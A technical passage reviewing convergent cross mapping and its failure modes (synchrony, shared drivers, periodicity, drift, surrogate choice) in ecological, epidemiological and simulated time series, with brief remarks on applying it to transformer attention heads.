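Amigó, Dale and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise* that typical noise-free systems with one-way driving are in generalised synchrony if and only if the smooth map from the response's delay vectors to the driver's has a continuous inverse. Cross mapping between such systems therefore works in both directions exactly when they are synchronised, so the direction of a coupling can be found only below the strength at which synchrony sets in (*Causality studied in reconstructed state space*, 2015).

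Even so, a synchronised pair can look one-way in a short recording. Suppose the linear system above has a deterministic driver that can be run backwards. Its present state fixes its whole history, and hence $y$, for any $a$ below 1. If two driver states are very close now but separate by a factor $c$ with each step into the past, their difference $k$ steps ago adds a term proportional to $a^{k-1}c^k$ to the difference in $y$. With $c = 1.5$, these terms shrink as $k$ grows if $a = 0.5$, because $ac = 0.75$. If $a = 0.9$, $ac = 1.35$ and the terms grow until the two histories are as far apart as the attractor allows. The function $\phi$ is still continuous but very rough, so close neighbours among the driver's delay vectors can have noticeably different values of $y$, and the reverse skill will rise slowly as the recording gets longer.

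Such functions occur. Amigó and colleagues cite a textbook example that can be tuned until $\phi$ is continuous everywhere but differentiable nowhere. *Chaos synchronization* (2024), a review, mentions experiments in which the function was not differentiable. Some physicists call the synchrony strong when $\phi$ is smooth and weak when it is not.

### How common it is

In *Robust methods to detect coupling among nonlinear dynamic time series*, Sauer and Sugihara (2024) found that even moderate one-way driving produces generalised synchrony in particular systems. It therefore seems less unusual than Sugihara and colleagues suggested in 2012, when they called it pathological. Amigó and colleagues also regard it as an exception unless the coupling is strong.

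One of their examples is a Lorenz system that drives a second Lorenz system with slightly different parameters. They added a multiple of the driver's $x$ variable to one of the response's three equations:

| Equation that receives the driving signal | When the systems synchronise |
|---|---|
| $y$ | Not at strength 5, but at strengths above about 10 |
| $x$ | Above about 20 |
| $z$ | At no strength they tried |

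Whether a strength of 15 produces synchrony therefore depends on where the signal enters. When a Rössler system drove a Lorenz system, the two also synchronised at moderate strengths if the signal entered the $x$ or $y$ equation.

Sauer and Sugihara then took 1,000 points from each Lorenz system, with the signal entering the $y$ equation, and applied a method related to cross mapping that uses the ranks of distances between delay vectors. It correctly found one-way driving at strength 5, but found links in both directions at strength 15. They conclude that, if the influence acts without a time lag, any method would struggle to tell strong one-way driving from real two-way coupling using the series alone. Granger's test does not avoid the problem, because separability fails here too.

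Yuan and Shou (2022) point out in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* that the degree of synchrony is not always apparent from a system's equations or a plot of its behaviour, so an analyst can't count on noticing it.

### Checking for synchrony with a second copy

Abarbanel and colleagues (1996), in *Generalized synchronization of chaos*, proposed the auxiliary-system test, a direct check for generalized synchronization that works when the response can be run again. The test starts an identical copy of the response from a different state and gives it the same driver. If the copy and the original end up behaving identically, the starting state no longer matters and the driver alone determines what the response does. As *Synchronization of Chaos* (2017) notes, this replaces a question about an unknown function $\phi$ with the much easier question of whether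 two series are equal.

In the linear example, the copies obey $y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,x(t)$ and $y'(t+1) = a\,y'(t) + b\,x(t)$. Subtracting one from the other removes the driver:

$$y(t+1) - y'(t+1) = a\,\big(y(t) - y'(t)\big)$$

After five steps, 3% of the initial difference remains when $a = 0.5$ and 59% when $a = 0.9$. These are the same factors as before, so the test measures the quantity that limits how well the driver's delay vectors can estimate the response.

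For nonlinear systems, the largest conditional Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a small difference between copies grows or shrinks. It is negative when the difference shrinks. In the linear example the exponent is $\ln a$, which is −0.69 for $a = 0.5$ and −0.11 for $a = 0.9$. *Effect of noise on generalized synchronization of chaos* (2013) reports that both the exponent and the copy test also work with noise.

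*Generalized Synchronization of Coupled Chaotic Systems* (2014) applies the copy test to two Rössler systems with different parameters. The response and its copy followed unrelated paths at a coupling strength of 0.15 but coincided at 0.20. A modest increase in coupling can therefore prevent cross mapping from finding the direction.

The test can mislead if the response can settle into several patterns under the same driver. *Intermittency transition to generalized synchronization in coupled time-delay systems* (2007) warns of this in systems with more than one basin of attraction, a basin being the set of starting states that lead to the same pattern. Amigó and colleagues conclude that agreement between copies doesn't quite prove synchrony with the driver, since both may have started in the same basin, though copies that stay apart do rule it out. Using more copies reduces the risk. Sauer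 and Sugihara used twelve random starting states and measured how far apart the copies remained.

The larger obstacle is practical. Ecologists cannot restart a wild fish population from another state under the same weather, so they must usually judge synchrony from recordings. An analyst with a model's weights can rerun the model from another state on the same input, and so does not have to rely on recordings alone.

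### Two responses to one driver

Suppose Z drives both X and Y, which have no effect on each other. Sugihara and colleagues argue that cross mapping should then find no link between X and Y, even if they are correlated. They tested this on a simulated fishery with two populations, where the same random environmental factor affects how many young each produces and some adults survive from one step to the next. The populations were significantly correlated, but cross-map skill, averaged over 500 randomly chosen segments of an 8,000-step run, did not converge over the library lengths they plotted. They say this proves that the populations are not coupled.

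That is too strong as a general claim, and Amigó and colleagues show where it fails. X's record recovers Z, and so does Y's. In most systems this does not allow anyone to get from Y to X, because one state of Z goes with many states of X. But if X is in generalised synchrony with Z, each state of Z goes with a single state of X. One can then go from Y's record to Z, and from Z to X. The outcome depends on which of the responses follows Z closely:

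| In synchrony with Z | What can be recovered | What cross mapping suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither X nor Y | Neither from the other | No link |
| X only | X from Y | X drives Y |
| Y only | Y from X | Y drives X |
| Both | Each from the other | X and Y drive each other |

Only the top row is right. The two middle rows are the most worrying, because most analysts would take a clean one-way result as the best evidence of driving. In those rows, the apparent driver is just the series that follows the hidden series more closely.

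A shared driver can give false positives even without perfect synchrony. Let $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + z(t)$ and $y(t+1) = 0.9\,y(t) + z(t)$, where $z$ is random and uncorrelated from step to step. Six successive values of $y$ determine five values of $z$, which almost determine $x$. With unlimited noise-free data, the best possible skill is above 0.999 for estimating $x$ from $y$ and about 0.90 for estimating $y$ from $x$. Neither variable affects the other, but an analyst who ranks links by skill would conclude that they drive each other and that $x$ has the stronger effect.

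Cross mapping gave the correct result in the simulated fishery because the populations kept substantial dynamics of their own. The method can therefore distinguish a correlation caused by a shared driver from a direct interaction, but before relying on it, an analyst has to establish that the driven processes also keep substantial dynamics of their own.

### Shared periods and trends

We can also recover one series from another when they share no common cause of interest. The clocks in separate rooms were one example. Their periods matched exactly, but Yuan and Shou show that this isn't necessary. If X repeats every 50 days and Z every 10, then X's position in its cycle determines Z's position, and X's delay vectors map continuously to Z. Cross mapping would therefore falsely indicate that Z drives X. Each position in Z's cycle goes with five positions in X's, so there is no reverse map and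 the false result again looks like one-way driving.

Trends have a similar effect. Yuan and Shou pair a wavy line that rises steadily with an unrelated series that follows a parabola. Because the rising series never returns to an earlier level, each of its delay vectors corresponds to a particular time. The other series changes smoothly with time, so it can be estimated from those vectors. Yuan and Shou know of no statistical test for this problem, but they mention a visual check that Clark and colleagues recommended in 2015, which is to colour each delay vector by its time and look for a steady gradient.

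### What a two-way result still establishes

Sugihara and colleagues say that even if strong forcing can't be excluded, convergence in both directions still implies "membership in a common dynamic system". That leaves four possibilities: X drives Y, Y drives X, each drives the other, or something else drives both. This inference assumes that the analyst has ruled out coincidences of period and trend, since two unconnected clocks can share a period without belonging to a common system in any useful sense.

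Yuan and Shou describe a widely accepted principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or both have a common cause. When synchrony remains possible, a two-way cross-map result leaves the same explanations open. It shows that the variables belong to the same dynamical system, but gives no more information about direction than an ordinary test of dependence would. It can still reveal a nonlinear relationship that correlation misses, as it does for the two species whose long-run correlation is almost zero.

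Cross mapping can also miss a real influence. *Causal Discovery in Symmetric Dynamic Systems with Convergent Cross Mapping* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the kind of symmetry that prevents the Lorenz system's Z coordinate from reconstructing the full attractor can also make a two-way link look one-way.

### Embedding theorems for driven systems

All this assumes that a response's delay vectors recover its driver, which Takens' theorem alone doesn't guarantee. Stark (1999), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing*, traces the gap to the word "typical". Under the theorem, arbitrarily close to any system there is one whose state can be reconstructed. But typical systems close to one with one-way driving have a little feedback from the response to the driver, so the theorem's conclusion could hold for all of them and still fail for the one-way system. Measurements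 raise the same problem, because a typical measurement close to one of the response alone would also depend slightly on the driver. Someone who measures the displacement of a driven pendulum, for example, doesn't expect the reading to depend directly on the phase of the driving force.

The argument for cross mapping requires a version of the delay embedding theorem that considers only one-way systems and measurements of the response, which Stark proved. If the driver has dimension $n$ and the response dimension $m$, then $E \geq 2(m+n)+1$ values of a typical measurement reconstruct both. For a two-dimensional driver and a three-dimensional response, the bound is eleven.

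The theorem places restrictions on the driver that regular cycles can violate. *Memory in Behavioral Models as Motion on a Slow Invariant Manifold* (2026) sets out the conditions for periodic forcing. For an $m$-dimensional response, the delay vector must have $E \ge 2m+3$ values, and no number of sampling intervals up to $E$ may add up to a whole number of periods. Monthly samples of a system with an annual cycle return to the same phase after twelve steps. A three-dimensional response needs nine values and can meet both conditions, but a five-dimensional one needs thirteen and cannot. A weaker version of the theorem, restricted to the twelve sampled phases, still applies and needs only $2m+1$ values.

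Stark also proved a version of the theorem for experimenters who know the driver's state, usually because they control it, as a researcher controls the text when replaying it through a language model.

Random driving is harder because a random input has no small set of states to reconstruct. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) extended the theory to this case. Its main result is that $2m+1$ values, where $m$ is the dimension of the response alone, are enough to reconstruct the response's state for typical systems and almost every sequence of random inputs. But the map from states to delay vectors now depends on the inputs that arrived during the window, and *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms* stresses that one must know those inputs even to define the map.

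Cross mapping compares delay vectors from different times as though one map applied to all of them. Under random driving, two nearly identical delay vectors can represent different states if different inputs produced them. Averaging over such neighbours can then give a poor estimate, however long the library is. Amigó and colleagues extend the cross map to noisy drivers as a family of maps, one for each noise sequence. They expect neighbours to remain informative when the noise is small. When it is large, an analyst would also have to record the inputs and compare only times when the inputs were similar.

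## Tests on simulated and recorded populations

Theory identifies the conditions under which cross mapping fails, but not how often they occur in practice. Researchers can measure error rates in simulations because they write the equations and so know every true link. Those rates apply only to systems that behave like the simulated one. Laboratory and field recordings test the method on data with real noise and drift. Researchers seldom know all the true links behind a recording, but they can check whether the method finds physically impossible links and whether a second recording gives the same answer.

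### The 2012 simulations

Sugihara and colleagues set CCM two tests that were harder than a single interacting pair. One was the simulated fishery described earlier, in which CCM correctly found no link between two populations that share an environment but do not affect each other. The number of young that population X produces is

$$R_x(t+1) = 3.1\,X(t)\,[1 - X(t)]\,e^{-0.3T}$$

where the environment $T$ takes a new random value at each step. The young join the adults several steps later, and 40% of adults survive from one step to the next. Population Y follows the same rules with slightly different constants. Sugihara and colleagues also ran four versions of Granger's test on this model. With 300 time steps, two of them gave the right answer. With 3,000 steps, none did.

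The model is a favourable case for cross mapping, because its environment has no cycle for the populations to share.

The other test was the five-species network, in which species 1, 2 and 3 affect one another and also affect species 4 and 5. Of the 20 possible directed links, 12 exist and eight do not. With a library length of 300, CCM classified all 20 correctly. The skill was 1.00 for each of the six links among the first three species and lower for the other six:

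| Link | Size of the direct effect in the equations | Cross-map skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.111 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.131 | 0.51 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.082 | 0.21 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.111 | 0.13 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Species 2 has by far the weakest effect on species 4, yet it is the one that can be recovered best from species 4's record. The equations suggest that this happens because species 1, 2 and 3 share a cycle. When their equations are run forward, the three populations oscillate around a steady state and almost repeat every five steps. A few successive values of any one population show where the group is in its cycle, and therefore roughly what the other two are doing. Species 4's record contains that cycle because species 1 and 3 affect it, so species 2 can be recovered from the record almost regardless of its direct effect on species 4.

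The same oscillation makes the six perfect scores weaker evidence for the method, since each of three series that share a cycle would be recoverable from the others, whichever was driving. The eight absent links are better evidence. Species 4 and 5 have chaotic dynamics of their own, which the cycle of the other three cannot determine, and CCM correctly found that neither affects any other species.

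### Two strains of one pathogen

*Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* (Cobey and Baskerville, 2016) tested CCM on simulations of two strains of a pathogen in one population. Each person is susceptible to, infected with or immune to each strain. Some people who encounter strain 2 also become immune to strain 1, so strain 2 can suppress strain 1, but strain 1 never affects strain 2. Both strains spread more easily at the same time of year, and their transmission rates also vary at random.

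Cobey and Baskerville ran 100 simulations for each combination of competition strength and noise. To give the method its best chance, they recorded monthly case counts over a thousand simulated years, or 12,000 values per strain, without measurement error. They first used convergence as the criterion, inferring a link if the skill was significantly higher with all the delay vectors than with the smallest usable library, which has $E+2$ vectors.

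With the competition removed, this test still found that strain 2 drove strain 1 in every run. It also frequently found that strain 1 drove strain 2, which was never true. When the strains oscillated in step, the test tended to find influence in both directions. When it found only the false link from strain 2 to strain 1, strain 1's period was often a whole multiple of strain 2's, like the cycles of 50 and 10 days in the earlier example. When the two strains had different frequencies, strain 2 also resembled the seasonal cycle closely enough to cause false links.

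Starting the comparison with only $E+2$ delay vectors probably contributed. At that size, the $E+1$ nearest neighbours are almost the whole library, so the estimate is close to an average over random times. Almost any dependence between two series will make the skill rise from there, and with 12,000 observations even a small rise can be statistically significant.

Cobey and Baskerville then tried several ways to rescue the convergence criterion:

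- **Yearly data.** Using annual totals instead of monthly ones reduced false links overall but missed some real ones. When strain 2's effect was strongest, the test also inferred the reverse link more often.
- **Differencing.** Replacing each annual value with its change from the previous one made little difference.
- **No seasons.** The errors persisted when they removed the seasonal cycle, because random variation alone made the strains oscillate.
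- **Other ways to build delay vectors.** Irregular lags, random combinations of lags, and lags chosen to maximise the cross-map skill all failed to solve the problem.

In all the runs with altered data or no seasons, the more strongly the two strains shared a period, the more likely the test was to find a link that did not exist.

A second criterion, based on the cross-map lag, did much better. It infers a link only if the best estimate is of a past value of the supposed driver. With 100 years of monthly data, it produced fewer false links, but it missed some real ones when competition was weak or when the noise was 5% or more of the transmission rate. Requiring convergence as well barely changed the results.

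### Shared noise, drift and start-up

Cobey and Baskerville used the lag criterion, which had worked best, to look for conditions under which the method fails. They gave two strains identical parameters, removed competition and seasons, and varied how strongly the strains' random noise was correlated. Correlated noise acts as a hidden shared driver. With 100 years of monthly data, the false-positive rate was lowest, at 5% to 6%, when the correlation was 0.75, and close to 24% when the noise was either identical or completely unrelated. With 1,000 years of annual data, the rate was between 5% and 9%, except when the noise was identical.

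Cobey and Baskerville conclude that the method will generally recognise independent strains if their noise is not perfectly correlated. The monthly results support this only weakly, because one of the two highest error rates occurred when the strains shared neither seasons nor noise. Those strains still had the same natural rhythm because their parameters were identical.

Noise could also help the lag criterion find the direction of driving. The criterion failed when strain 2 strongly drove an identical strain 1 with almost no noise, but it consistently found the right direction when the strains had different transmission rates and modest noise, even if the noise was perfectly correlated.

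Slow change in the system did more damage than modest noise. Cobey and Baskerville chose two values of strain 1's transmission rate, 0.30 and 0.32 per day, at which the method worked well. They then let the rate drift from one to the other over a century:

| Strain 1's transmission rate | Real link missed, per 100 runs | False link found, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.32 | 12 | 1 |
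| Drifting from 0.30 to 0.32 | 29 | 44 |

A drift of less than 7% in one parameter therefore made false links common, even though the method had worked with the parameter fixed at either end of that range. Such drift would make the method unreliable for searching many pairs for a few real links. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 pairs, of which 100 are really linked. At the error rates for a parameter fixed at 0.32, the analyst would find 88 real links and nine false ones, but with drift they would find 71 real links and 396 false ones.

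In another test, Cobey and Baskerville started each run far from equilibrium and analysed only the first hundred years, before the system had settled. Strain 2 drove strain 1 in every run, but the method detected this in only 19 of 100. It detected the reverse in 21, so its output was no help in identifying the direction. When they analysed the same system after it had settled, the method detected the true link in all 100 runs.

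These results come from one epidemic model, and the exact percentages will not carry over to other systems, but the sources of error are more general. Each either breaks an assumption of the embedding theorem or creates a map without a causal link, and a researcher with a single recording may not be able to tell whether any of them is present.

### Comparisons with other methods and coupling strengths

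The two-species model can also mislead CCM without seasons, noise or drift. In *Inferring causality from noisy time series data*, Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues let X drive Y, gave Y no effect on X, and changed only the strength of the driving. The false link at strength 0.5, mentioned earlier, was part of a less regular pattern:

| Effect of X on Y | Skill for X, estimated from Y | Skill for Y, estimated from X | Apparent result |
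|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Converges to 0.89 | Stays around 0.36 | X drives Y (correct) |
| 0.2 | Close to 1 almost at once | Close to 1 almost at once | Strong influence both ways |
| 0.5 | Converges to 0.96 | Converges to 0.43 | Influence both ways, mostly from X |
| 2.0 | Very high throughout | Stays around 0.8 | Strong influence both ways |

The series were synchronised at coupling strength 2.0 but not at 0.2, where X's values fell into a few narrow bands and made Y almost periodic. For library lengths below about 100, Y was easier to estimate from X than X was from Y, so an analyst with a short recording might have concluded that Y drove X. Increasing the coupling from 0.2 to 0.5 made the result less misleading, so an analyst cannot assume that cross mapping is safe below some threshold strength.

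The shape of the curve did give a warning. Mønster and colleagues fitted the skill at each library length with

$$\rho(L) = \alpha e^{-\gamma L} + \rho_\infty$$

where $\rho_\infty$ is the plateau and $\gamma$ the speed of approach. The formula fitted well at strengths 0.1 and 0.5 but not at 0.2 or 2.0, where the skill was high from the start instead of rising gradually. Checking the fit would therefore have exposed two of the three misleading results. It would not have exposed the one at 0.5.

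They also added random disturbances to both populations at every step, which lowered the skill but had less effect on how quickly it converged. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) also reports that noise made CCM less reliable in its tests and that the method does poorly on random series.

Older methods are not a safe substitute for cross mapping. *Comparison of six methods for the detection of causality* (Krakovská et al., 2018) evaluates three forms of Granger's test, transfer entropy, cross mapping, and a method that checks whether adding one series improves predictions of the other. The seven data sets range from linear models to coupled chaotic systems and include short and noisy versions. The standard and extended Granger tests worked only on the linear models. The other four methods did better on the complex systems, but they differed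 considerably in how well they identified the direction of influence and distinguished influence from correlation.

*Causality indices for bivariate time series data* compares ten measures on four simulated systems and notes that researchers do not agree on a single definition of causality for time series. A ranking of methods will therefore depend partly on which systems are tested and what the test's designers count as a cause.

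### A laboratory culture and a fishery

The best-understood recording in the 2012 paper comes from a laboratory experiment with *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, and its prey, *Paramecium*. The biologist B. G. Veilleux had found conditions under which the two populations keep rising and falling together in a dish, and an experimenter counted both every 12 hours. Sugihara and colleagues removed the first ten counts, when the populations were still settling, and applied CCM to the remaining 60 or so with $E = 3$. They could estimate each species from the other, with skills between about 0.65 and 0.9. The estimates of the predator from the prey were better, which they took to mean that the predator affects the prey more strongly than vice versa.

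Both links certainly exist, because one species eats the other. The experiment therefore shows that CCM can detect real influence in about 60 noisy measurements, but not that it can reject a false link. If two populations share a cycle, CCM should recover each from the other even when the influence runs only one way. The conclusion about relative strength is even less secure, because skill poorly reflected the size of the direct effects in the five-species model.

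Sugihara and colleagues also analysed the relationship between Californian sardines and anchovies. In the twentieth century, catches of one species were high when catches of the other were low. Biologists disagreed about whether the two species competed or responded differently to changes in the ocean. Fish scales in the seabed off Santa Barbara show that the negative correlation disappears over much longer periods.

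The data were annual catches from 1928 to 2006 and sea temperatures measured at two piers. Using CCM, Sugihara and colleagues found no significant link between sardine and anchovy in either direction. They could recover temperature from the catch records of both species, but could not recover either species' catches from the temperature record. They conclude that the two species do not interact and that temperature, or something that varies with it, weakly drives both. Because catches also depend on fishing, they repeated the analysis with surveys of eggs and larvae and found the same pattern.

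Sardines do not affect sea temperature, so part of this result can be checked. CCM correctly found no such influence, while the most common form of Granger's test found one. Language models allow far more checks of this kind. In the model with 1,024 heads described earlier, the wiring rules out influence in 539,648 of the 1,047,552 ordered pairs of heads on replay, so any link a method finds among those pairs is an error.

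The claim that sardine and anchovy do not interact is much less certain. The skills for temperature were below 0.4, so the fish records accounted for less than 16% of its variation. With fewer than 80 yearly values, the test could easily miss competition that left a weaker signal in the records than temperature did.

### Testing significance with one recording

An ocean has only one history, and Yuan and Shou compare this problem to deciding whether diabetes and vision loss are related by examining a single patient. Successive values of a series depend on one another, so even a long recording can contain much less independent evidence than its number of values would imply. Researchers usually address this by comparing the real result with results from surrogate series, but this works only if the surrogates reproduce whatever made the original series regular.

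Yuan and Shou measured how often surrogate tests find a false relationship between simulated pairs of unrelated island populations. They tested ordinary correlation, but cross mapping is prone to the same false positives. At a threshold that should give 5% false positives, surrogates made by shuffling the values gave between 30% and 92%, because shuffling destroys the dependence between successive values. A better method splits the series into sine waves and shifts each by a random amount, which preserves the power spectrum. Its false positive rate was 4% when the populations fluctuated around a steady level, but 21% when they wandered without returning to one.

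Yuan and Shou recommend that researchers with about 20 or more independent repetitions of an experiment compare pairs of series from the same repetition with pairs from different repetitions, which avoids the need for artificial series. Ecologists rarely have that many repetitions, but someone studying a language model can generate thousands of separate answers and could test head A's series against head B's series from other answers. This would remove false links caused by coincidences between unrelated series, but a driver that both heads share within one answer could still produce a false link.

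### Childhood infections in two cities

Cobey and Baskerville used a second recording as a check. They took weekly case counts of measles, mumps, whooping cough, polio, scarlet fever and chickenpox in New York City between 1906 and 1953, and applied the lag criterion, which had performed best in their simulations. Six of the 30 possible links were significant:

- polio appeared to drive mumps and chickenpox
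- scarlet fever appeared to drive mumps and polio
- chickenpox and whooping cough appeared to drive measles

At a threshold of 5%, chance alone should produce one or two false links in 30 tests. But the highest false positive rate in the simulations of unconnected strains was about 24%, which would produce about seven.

They then analysed the same six diseases in Chicago over the same period. None of the New York links appeared there, though at least some should have if they reflected biology. Instead, whooping cough appeared to drive scarlet fever and chickenpox, and a link from polio to measles fell just short of significance. If six links in one city and two in the other were drawn at random from the 30 possibilities, they would not overlap 63% of the time, so the results look much like chance.

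Building the delay vectors from random combinations of lags changed the results again. Only one of the original eight links reappeared, two others changed direction, and the cities still had no link in common.

The links also made little biological sense. Polio typically infected children aged 12 to 17 in this period and mumps those aged six or seven, so it is hard to see how polio could have controlled mumps. The supposed causes typically preceded their effects by one to three years. Cobey and Baskerville consider changes in birth rates and behaviour, noise, measurement error and poor reconstruction as possible explanations and conclude that the inferred links are untrustworthy.

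They go further and argue that state-space reconstruction is justified only for systems that researchers already understand well, where they usually know the causes anyway. A transformer is unusual because researchers know its equations and wiring completely, but not which of the many possible influences matter for a given text. The method could therefore still add information if the model met its assumptions.

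### Influenza and humidity

The most direct dispute over CCM concerned the effect of weather on influenza. In temperate countries, outbreaks follow the seasons closely, but tropical outbreaks are less regular and harder to explain by correlation. In *Global environmental drivers of influenza*, Deyle and colleagues (2016) applied CCM to outbreak records from both regions. The records covered nearly 20 years, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Uncovers Pattern in Global Flu Outbreaks*. Deyle and colleagues concluded that absolute humidity (the amount of water vapour in the air) drives influenza worldwide, and that temperature does so to a lesser extent. The effect of humidity was U-shaped and appeared to change at around 75 °F.

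Humidity and influenza can both follow the calendar, so each may be recoverable from the other even if neither influences the other. To account for this, Deyle and colleagues made surrogate series by calculating the average for each time of year, shuffling the departures from those averages, and adding them back. Each surrogate has the same seasonal cycle as the original but a random sequence of unusually high and low values. If cross-map skill is higher for the real series than for the surrogates, the difference should come from something other than the season.

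Cobey and Baskerville tried this test on their simulated strains and found a high rate of false positives. One likely reason is that shuffling the departures removes their persistence. Humid weeks tend to follow one another in the real series but not in the surrogates. The real series is therefore smoother than its surrogates and may be easier to estimate from any other smooth series. Yuan and Shou found the same weakness in plain shuffling. The simulations covered influence between two strains, so they do not give an error rate for the weather's influence on a disease.

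In 2017 Baskerville and Cobey applied the objection to the influenza study itself, in a letter titled *Does influenza drive absolute humidity?* Influenza obviously does not, so the question tests the method in the same way as asking whether fish warm the sea. In a published reply, Sugihara, Deyle and Ye attributed the criticism to misconceptions about synchrony and seasonal drivers.

If the seasons drive influenza strongly enough, the theory predicts that cross mapping will work in both directions, so a reverse link does not refute the claim that humidity affects influenza. But in that case the forward link is not evidence of direction. Researchers already know the direction because outbreaks cannot change the weather. Humidity could also be recoverable from the case counts if the season drove influenza by some other route, such as school terms.

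The conclusion about humidity may well be right. Brown University (2026) describes a more recent study in which a common relationship between temperature, humidity and transmission explains outbreaks from cold regions to the tropics. The study supports this conclusion but is only weak evidence that CCM is reliable, because theory and laboratory experiments had predicted the U-shaped effect before Deyle and colleagues looked for it.

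*Ozone as an environmental driver of influenza* compares CCM with a regression model and PCMCI+ (a method that tests each lagged link while accounting for other variables) on weekly data from US states between 2010 and 2015. All three methods found that higher ozone reduced influenza a week later. The regression and PCMCI+ also found an effect of the previous week's humidity, with p-values far below one in a million. CCM estimated a humidity effect in the same direction, but its p-value of 0.014 did not meet the study's threshold for a detection.

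## Proposed repairs and how far they help

Researchers have tried to fix these errors by adding steps to cross mapping or replacing its score. Each repair targets a particular cause of error, so a method that removes indirect links may not prevent errors caused by synchrony.

### Using time lags to find the direction

An influence takes time to act, so a response should contain more information about its driver's past than about its driver's future. Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015) turned this into a test of direction in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*. They used the delay vector $\mathbf{y}(t)$ to estimate $X(t+l)$ instead of $X(t)$, for a range of cross-map lags $l$ (negative for the past of X, positive for its future), and looked for the lag that gave the highest skill.

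Suppose Y copies X one step late, so that $Y(t) = X(t-1)$, and the delay vectors contain a single value. Y's value now is X's value one step earlier, so the best lag for estimating X from Y is −1. X's value now is Y's value one step later, so the best lag for estimating Y from X is +1. The skill is perfect in both directions, but the positive lag shows that Y does not drive X. If X and Y drove each other, both lags should be negative.

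In the two-species model, where each population affects the other one step later, the best lag was −1 in both directions. Ye and colleagues then made X drive Y so strongly that the two synchronised. The best lag was negative for estimating X from Y and positive for estimating Y from X, which correctly indicated one-way driving. The test also worked reliably on similar systems with randomly chosen coefficients.

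Accounting for lags can also correct conclusions about strength. In Veilleux's predator and prey experiment, the best lag was −1 (12 hours) for estimating the predator from the prey and −4 (two days) for estimating the prey from the predator. These lags make biological sense because predation reduces the prey at once, but predators need time to turn food into offspring. At these lags, cross mapping was about equally skillful in both directions. The earlier conclusion that the predator had the stronger effect came from comparing both directions at lag zero.

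In a simulated chain of four species, the best lag was about −2 for direct links, −4 for links through one other species and −6 for the link through two. A long lag therefore suggests that a link is indirect, although a slow direct influence would also produce a long lag.

The test's result can be ambiguous because a delay vector covers a stretch of time. Ye and colleagues point out that any best lag between $-(E-1)\tau$ and 0 is compatible with an undelayed influence. Long delay vectors can also hide the positive lag. In the copying example with $E = 6$, X's delay vector contains $X(t)$ to $X(t-5)$, which are the same numbers as $Y(t+1)$ to $Y(t-4)$, so the skill is perfect at every lag from +1 to −4. A little noise could put the peak at −2, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that Y drives X.

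Cycles make the sign of the lag ambiguous. If both series repeat every ten steps, a lag of +2 is the same as a lag of −8, and the answer depends on which lags the analyst tries. A shared driver can be a worse problem. If Z reaches X after one step and Y after three, then $X(t) = Z(t-1)$ and $Y(t) = Z(t-3)$, so $Y(t) = X(t-2)$, and the best lags are −2 and +2, the same as if X drove Y. These weaknesses may help explain why Cobey and Baskerville still found many false links with a lag criterion.

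The delay must also be long enough to detect. In a transformer, an attention head can affect one in a later layer within a single generation step, which leaves no lag between their time series.

### Choosing surrogate series

A negative lag means little if unrelated series of the same kind would give equally high skill. Some analysts set a minimum skill by hand. *Reconstructing systematic persistent impacts of promotional marketing with empirical nonlinear dynamics* uses an example cutoff of 0.33, and six of twelve candidate drivers of a brand's weekly sales pass it. That study also tests each link for statistical significance, which is the usual purpose of surrogate series.

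The kinds of surrogate differ in which features of the data they keep:

| Surrogate | What it keeps | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | The values, but not their order | Any series in which successive values are similar |
| Sine-wave components with random shifts | The power spectrum | Series that wander or trend, or that consist of rare spikes |
| Seasonal averages plus shuffled departures | The average yearly cycle | Series in which unusual spells last for several steps |
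| The whole series shifted in time, with its end joined to its start | Almost all of the series' own structure | Trends, which create a jump at the join |
| The same quantity from another run | All of the series' own structure, including trends common to every run | Drivers that two series share within one run |

The effect of a poor choice is easiest to calculate for ordinary correlation. Take two unrelated series of 300 steps, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus new random noise. After shuffling, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.058$, so a test at the 5% level accepts any correlation beyond about ±0.113. But the correlation between the original series has a standard deviation of

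$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{300}\cdot\frac{1+0.9^2}{1-0.9^2}} \approx 0.178$$

because 300 such similar values carry only as much information as about 31 independent ones. Roughly half of all unrelated pairs would pass the test. This is in line with the high false positive rates that Yuan and Shou measured for shuffled surrogates.

Even ideal surrogates help to rule out only coincidence, not synchrony or a shared driver, and they can't establish which series drives the other.

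### Removing indirect links

If X drives Z and Z drives Y, cross mapping finds a link from X to Y, and surrogates support it because the dependence is real. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Partial cross mapping eliminates indirect causal influences*, check how much of this link a third recorded series can account for. To test whether X drives Y directly or only through Z, they proceed as follows:

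1. Estimate Z from Y's delay vectors.
2. Build delay vectors from the estimated Z and use them to estimate X. This is the indirect estimate.
3. Estimate X from Y's delay vectors. This is the direct estimate.
4. Calculate the correlation between X and the direct estimate while controlling for the indirect one.

At each cross mapping they try several lags and keep the best. Let $r_d$ be the correlation between X and the direct estimate, $r_i$ the correlation between X and the indirect estimate, and $r_{di}$ the correlation between the two estimates. The final score is the size of the partial correlation

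$$\varrho_D = \frac{r_d - r_i\, r_{di}}{\sqrt{(1-r_i^2)(1-r_{di}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_d = 0.80$, $r_i = 0.79$ and $r_{di} = 0.98$. Then $\varrho_D$ is about 0.21. This is below the cutoff of 0.5 that Leng and colleagues used for their three-species simulations, so the analyst classifies the link as indirect. Now suppose Z's record is noisy, which lowers $r_i$ to 0.60 and $r_{di}$ to 0.70. Then $\varrho_D$ rises to about 0.67, and the analyst mistakes the same indirect link for a direct one.

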